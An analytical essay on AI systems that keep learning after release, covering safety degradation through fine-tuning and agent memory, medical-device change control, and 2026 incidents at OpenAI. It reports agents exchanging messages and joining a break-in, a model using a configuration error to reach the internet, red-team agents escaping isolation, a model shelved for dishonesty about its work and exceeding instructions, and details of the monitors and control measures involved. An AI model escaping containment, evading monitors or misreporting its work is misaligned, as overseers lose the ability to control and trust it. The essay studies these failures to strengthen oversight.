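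The argument also combines learning from trial and error with continued learning after release, which developers can adopt separately. AlphaProof learned from experience in training, and a company could freeze such a system and sell it. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this with models they train by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. A shortage of human text is a reason to train systems by trial and error, but it isn't by itself a reason to keep them learning after release.

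The reason to keep learning after training is that much useful knowledge doesn't exist until someone starts the job. No training text explains why one hospital's scheduling system fails on Thursdays. A frozen model could learn this too if it kept its context and good notes, and the ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence for that. After its July test, OpenAI advised developers to retain the model's reasoning and use compaction. Notes are also practical because a person can read, correct or delete them.

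Notes suit these games, however, because a short list of rules is enough to play them well. Many skills are harder to write down, as Scott pointed out about chess grandmasters. A person who has read a complete manual on the violin still can't play one. If a skill consists of thousands of small adjustments, the natural place to store it in a language model is the parameters, where pretraining stores skills of this kind.

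Some systems do change their parameters in use. In test-time training, software briefly trains a model on material from the current problem before the model answers. The best entry in the 2024 ARC Prize competition used this technique and scored 53.5% on the private puzzles of the first ARC test. The 2025 winner also used it, with a model of only four billion parameters, and scored 24% on the second ARC test. The training serves only the current problem, so a system can discard the changes before it starts the next one.

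Corrections are harder to keep than to make, because training on a new example can spoil a model's answer to an old one. For example, a tiny model might multiply two inputs by two weights and add the results. With weights (1, 1), it correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1), but it answers 1 for the input (1, 0), where the correct answer is 3. Adding the error of 2 to the first weight fixes the second answer, but the weights are now (3, 1), so the model answers 4 for the input (1, 1). Weights of (3, −1) would get both right, and the model would approach them if it kept training on both examples. Developers can do this with stored training data, but a model that learns while in use has to keep retraining on a growing number of old examples to stop new ones from spoiling its answers.

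In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a language model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. Reinforcement learning rewarded notes that led to better answers when the passage was no longer in the prompt. The model then answered 47.0% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But as it trained on one passage after another, its performance on the earlier ones declined.

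Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the two consider synthetic data, which models generate for training, "a big mistake". Zweiger and colleagues' model trained on such data, so Oak Lab will need another way for its agents to learn new things without forgetting old ones.

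## 2019 to 2026: testing systems that go on learning

### How quickly a test result goes out of date

A safety test describes a system as it was on the day of the test. If a developer tests a frozen model in March and changes nothing, the result still holds in June, as long as people use the model in much the same way. A system that keeps learning, like the agents Sutton and Javed want to build, may be quite different by June, even if it has done only ordinary work.

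Companies had begun to let customers fine-tune language models, which means training a finished model further on their own examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small amount of this training can undo a model's safety behaviour. Ten deliberately harmful examples were enough to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with almost any harmful request. Customers could also weaken a model's safety behaviour unintentionally, though less severely, by training it on harmless, widely used data.

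Training a model on new examples can worsen its answers to old ones, and can also make it stop refusing requests it should refuse. Unless the new examples include such requests, the error signal doesn't reflect the lost refusals.

In those experiments, people chose the extra examples. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied systems that generate their own tasks or learn from their own past work. They call self-improvement "misevolution" when it changes an agent in unintended and harmful ways. They looked for it in the model's parameters, its memory, the tools it writes or downloads, and how several agents divide up a job.

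Every model tested scored worse on safety after training on material it had generated. In a repeat of the training with two small models, safety was measured every ten steps for 200 steps and declined gradually. Developers can easily miss a decline like this. If a company accepts any update that lowers the safety score by no more than two points, twenty updates that each lower it by one point will all pass, and the final version will score 20 points below the first. To catch the decline, the company would need to compare each update with the version it originally approved.

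The memory experiment is more surprising because the model's parameters never changed. The agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and wrote down strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt.

| | Without the strategies | With the strategies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Produced working harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% |

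In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent with strategies apparently tried and failed. These figures alone don't show what was wrong with the strategies. A long list of advice on getting code to work may have led the agent to treat every request as a request to repair code.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short histories of an agent's work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including the feedback the agent had received, and gave them to seven leading models along with a new request. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had earned good feedback, even though it was now against the interests of the user or the business. One medical assistant, whose history showed good feedback for reassurance, told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Since the researchers wrote the histories, the 60% figure measures how models respond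 to a misleading record, not how often agents build up such records on their own. But a developer who tested the same models with empty memories would have been unlikely to find the fault.

A model can also go wrong simply because it runs for longer than it did in testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees used a model trained for long tasks and encountered failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew the model, built new tests from the failures, and then restored limited access. The company was able to learn from those errors because only a limited group had access to the model.

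### Locked and adaptive medical software

Medical device regulators had to deal with changing software earlier than most. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished locked algorithms, which do not change with use and always give the same result for the same input, from adaptive ones, which change through a defined learning process. The AI devices it had authorised by then were typically locked. Under its usual rules, a significant change to a device could require a new application, so a program that improved every week might be awaiting authorisation most of the time.

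The distinction between locked and learning algorithms doesn't fit language models well. A frozen model learns nothing, but it can give different answers to the same question, so it meets only half of the FDA's description of a locked algorithm.

The FDA proposed to approve some changes in advance. In 2022 Congress gave it explicit power to do this, and the agency issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024. A manufacturer can now submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release changes that follow the plan without a new application.

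The European Union's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act, or a change to the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial. Article 15 also requires developers of such systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

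### An eye-screening program through its updates

Suppose a manufacturer sells a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Its plan allows it to retrain the program every three months on new photographs. Before each release, it must test the new version on photographs of 1,000 patients that it never uses for training. The first update gives these results:

| | Approved version | Retrained version |
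| --- | --- | --- |
| Diseased patients identified, out of 200 | 180 | 186 |
| Of these, patients photographed with an older camera, out of 40 | 36 | 30 |
| Healthy patients correctly cleared, out of 800 | 720 | 736 |

The new version is better overall but much worse with the older camera, perhaps because few of the new photographs were taken with it. The manufacturer can release this version if the plan requires the program to identify at least 88% of diseased patients overall, but not if it requires 88% for each type of camera. The FDA approves the rule for judging updates but never sees most of the updates, so a poorly chosen rule matters more than it would for a locked device. Choosing the rule is the same problem as choosing Mitchell's performance measure, except that a regulator now has to agree to the choice.

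The manufacturer collects more photographs from older cameras, retrains the program, passes the stricter test and releases the update. A year later, it wants the program to detect glaucoma as well. That is a new intended use, so the plan doesn't cover it in the United States, and it would be a substantial modification in Europe.

The more versions a manufacturer tests, the more likely it is that at least one bad version will pass by luck. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, and the manufacturer tests 20 bad versions over five years, the chance that at least one will pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

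The feedback loop is harder to notice. Suppose clinics send patients to a specialist only if the program identifies the disease, and record everyone else as healthy. If the approved version misses 20 of every 200 diseased patients, the records will list those 20 as healthy. Retraining on these records teaches the program to miss similar patients. If the manufacturer tests the program on the same records, it will appear to find every case.

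Clinics could break the loop by sending a random one in 20 of the cleared patients to a specialist anyway. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 of them diseased, the program clears 740, so the specialist would examine 37 extra people and find about one missed case. That is expensive, but without some such check the program never receives an error signal for missed cases, which are its most serious mistakes.

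Approval in advance works when the task is narrow and experts can agree on the right answers. An office assistant that edits its own notes after every job may change in more ways than its developer could list in an application. Memento-Skills applies the same principle automatically. It tests each rewritten skill and can cancel the change, but only for skills that it has a way to test.

### Practising on real computers

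DQN could lose thousands of games of Frostbite without harming anyone, because each game ran in a simulator and started afresh. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks that involve running code, installing software and sending requests to other machines. A mistake during one of these tasks can affect a computer that the developer doesn't own, and restarting the task won't undo the effect.

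Trial-and-error training needs variety, since a model that always does the same thing never finds anything better. It also needs many attempts, so even rare behaviour is likely to appear during training. If one attempt in a million includes an attack on an outside computer, a run of 100,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of including at least one attack, and a run of ten million is almost certain to include one.

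If the attack helps the model complete its task, training will make it more common. In the method that compares eight attempts at a time, the software reinforces a success in proportion to the gap between its reward and the average. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. When six of the eight attempts succeed without breaking a rule, the gap is 0.25 for each success. When only one succeeds, by breaking a rule, the gap is 0.875. Training therefore reinforces rule-breaking most strongly on problems that the model can't yet solve within the rules.

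A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, bore out this concern in July 2026. OpenAI traced the break-in to an internal research model that it never intended to release, which came from reinforcement learning runs that began in May and June. OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR thought they attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

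The break-in happened during an evaluation, not while software was adjusting the model's parameters, so it is indirect evidence about training. But it does show that a model can harm outsiders before release. Many safeguards depend on the assumption that it can't, because they apply when a company is about to deploy a model.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and it restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The company cited the break-in and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach OpenAI's highest danger level for cybersecurity.

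OpenAI had been monitoring its most advanced training runs and internal use of its models, but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring of all such runs and tests for its more capable models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

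The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors detect suspicious activity. If a likely breach is serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the work if they can't. An agent may therefore run for an hour before anyone stops it, which is long enough to do a good deal.

The next serious incident happened during training. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that on 20 September a model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet and sent a query to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

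During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown flaws, escaped from their isolated environments and reached the live internet. The agents did not find an easy route that would also have hidden their activity from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

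Outsiders have checked only some of this. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in a separate review. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

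In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says developers should now train frontier models with no live internet access. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. During training, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain at that stage how the model will behave. It has also built a control that, IT之家 reports, stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though someone still has to notice the problem and give the order.

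David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until this autumn, thinks the company fixes problems only after they emerge. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (2026), he thinks AI companies should learn from aviation and nuclear engineering instead of relying on "iterative deployment", or trial and error. The dates partly support him, since OpenAI tightened its rules after each incident. But its search for escape routes in September also found faults before they were exploited in any known incident, which is what Robinson wants more of. Bostrom's objection to trial and error applies only if an incident leaves nobody able to tighten the rules.

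### Arguing in advance that a training run is safe

Companies in aviation and nuclear power often have to write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed something similar for the period before deployment, saying that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of ability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

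A safety case for an aircraft describes the aircraft, but nobody can describe in advance the model that a training run will produce. A safety case for a training run therefore has to be about its conditions, such as which systems the model can access, who will notice if it misbehaves and what will make them stop the run. The FDA's change plans are similar, except that a manufacturer can say what its program will get better at, such as reading retinas, whereas a laboratory trains its model partly to find out what it will learn.

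The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) lists some of the guidelines:

- Staff and agents should look for training tasks that reward cheating, and repair them.
- Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning. A model that earns reward for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide a bad plan, and monitors would lose a useful source of evidence.
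- Developers should keep records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.
- They should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a limit above which they will not proceed.

Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), explains that before a training run can be approved, another employee has to write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then consider the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. A safety case can also become invalid after approval, so the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on it if someone discovers a new problem that may invalidate it, such as a security flaw.

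The dissenting report is a good idea, because people who want a run to go ahead are poor judges of the case for it. But its author and everyone with a veto work for a company that profits from better models. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it asked for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A reviewer inside the company would feel the same pressure. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover an agent that learns from its notes after release.

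On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will have six people inside the company for four months. They will assess, among other claims, whether training has given models an incentive to work secretly against their developers. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but may not ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but points out that it gives assessors less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

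### Which systems safety work takes in

All these precautions concern a few very capable models. How people define AI safety determines whether the precautions are most of the field or a small part of it.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. These systems do not have to keep learning to be covered. The report's scope includes a frozen language model but not the eye-screening program, even if that program retrains itself every night.

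Developers organise their own policies by what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though the company says its other safety work deals with smaller harms. Neither the 346 deaths in the two 737 MAX crashes nor the harm from Robodebt would have reached that level. Robodebt was also not instantaneous, and its financial harm could be remedied.

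Learning matters both to what these policies cover and to when companies test their models. The self-improvement category concerns systems that could help to build better ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds that companies typically plan evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. The thresholds are still based on what a model can do when it is tested, not on how quickly it could learn to do more.

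OpenAI's latest proposal, from 30 November, would base shared thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower when it predicts better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the model's average penalty, −ln *p*. If the average penalty is 0.69, the perplexity is 2, and the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. Such a threshold would classify models by how much they had learned from their prediction errors, which is closer to a learning criterion than anything in the laws.

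But perplexity would measure only one kind of learning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. It also wouldn't capture anything an agent learned from its notes. OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other evaluations for this first threshold, which would depend on whether developers can still monitor their models reliably.

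In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think the field of AI safety should be much wider. On their account, it includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing or deploying AI systems. They find that many researchers accept this in principle but in practice treat the field as the study of catastrophes that future systems might cause, which makes research on bias, privacy or misinformation seem marginal. They also reject the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, because this would exclude philosophical work and proposals for regulation.

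They ask which definition of "AI safety" would best explain what the central research programmes have in common and help to reduce harm, not what the term usually means. A field's boundaries affect which work gets funding and whom governments consult. If a narrow definition excludes people who know how to prevent harm, that is a practical reason to widen it.

Shao and colleagues' experiments support the claim that ordinary and catastrophic harms should be studied together. Accumulating experience that nobody checked can lead one agent to hand out refunds because customers liked them and another to stop refusing dangerous requests. A researcher who studied only the second kind of failure might miss an easy way to investigate both.

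People can't learn to prevent catastrophes by trial and error, which is a good reason to have specialists in them but doesn't require a narrower definition of the field. Medicine has specialists in rare fatal diseases without defining itself by them. A more serious objection to the broad definition is that it doesn't determine how to divide a limited budget. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge each project on its merits, but two people who accept the definition may still disagree completely about whether bias or loss of control deserves the next million dollars.

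They count work on compensating people whom AI has harmed as mainly a matter of justice rather than safety, and their definition of AI safety covers only "AI systems". If AI means machines that learn from error, then preventing another Robodebt is not AI safety even under this broad definition, because Robodebt's program never learned. A researcher who wants to include every harmful automated decision has to widen the definitions of both AI and safety.

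### The laboratory as the learner

A company can release a frozen model, study its failures, and use what it finds to train the next one. No single model has learned after release, but the company's products as a series have. Dietterich's point about boundaries applies here too, because if we count the whole laboratory as the system, it learns from error all the time. This was also true when people did all the learning, but the models now do some of the work.

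Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure would be too high if they overrated their own contribution. No outsider has confirmed the result. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), mentions the figure among a critic's reasons for doubting that the company's conduct matches its warnings.

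Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it does not mean that research goes 26% faster. Suppose all tasks take people equally long and must be done one after another. If Claude did its share instantly and without supervision, the work would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Supervision would reduce the gain. If Claude's share were 90%, the work would be ten times as fast, so most of the possible acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks that still need people.

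Reports from OpenAI also suggest that people are still necessary. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) says that, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI wrote in a September post that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* (2026).

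Testing each version of a model can show that a new one is worse than the last. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), OpenAI shelved its planned GPT-6.1 Astra in September after tests found that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond its instructions. The company hopes to train later models from the same base.

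Such errors are harder to catch when models help to check their successors. OpenAI already uses agents to attack its own research systems, and its guidelines recommend using them to clean up training data. If one model tends to overlook a certain kind of cheating, it may leave examples in the data used to train the next model, which may then overlook it too. The eye-screening program has the same problem when it retrains on records that contain its own mistakes. A specialist can check that program by examining a random sample of patients. People in a laboratory can examine a sample of what the models approved, but that sample will be a smaller share of the work as the models take over more of it.

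Since 2026, Anthropic's main safety policy has included reports on the company's overall risks as well as tests of individual models. Company-wide reports suit a laboratory that changes continuously, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company can change the policy whenever it likes. The reports are due every three to six months. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude's share of its research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.
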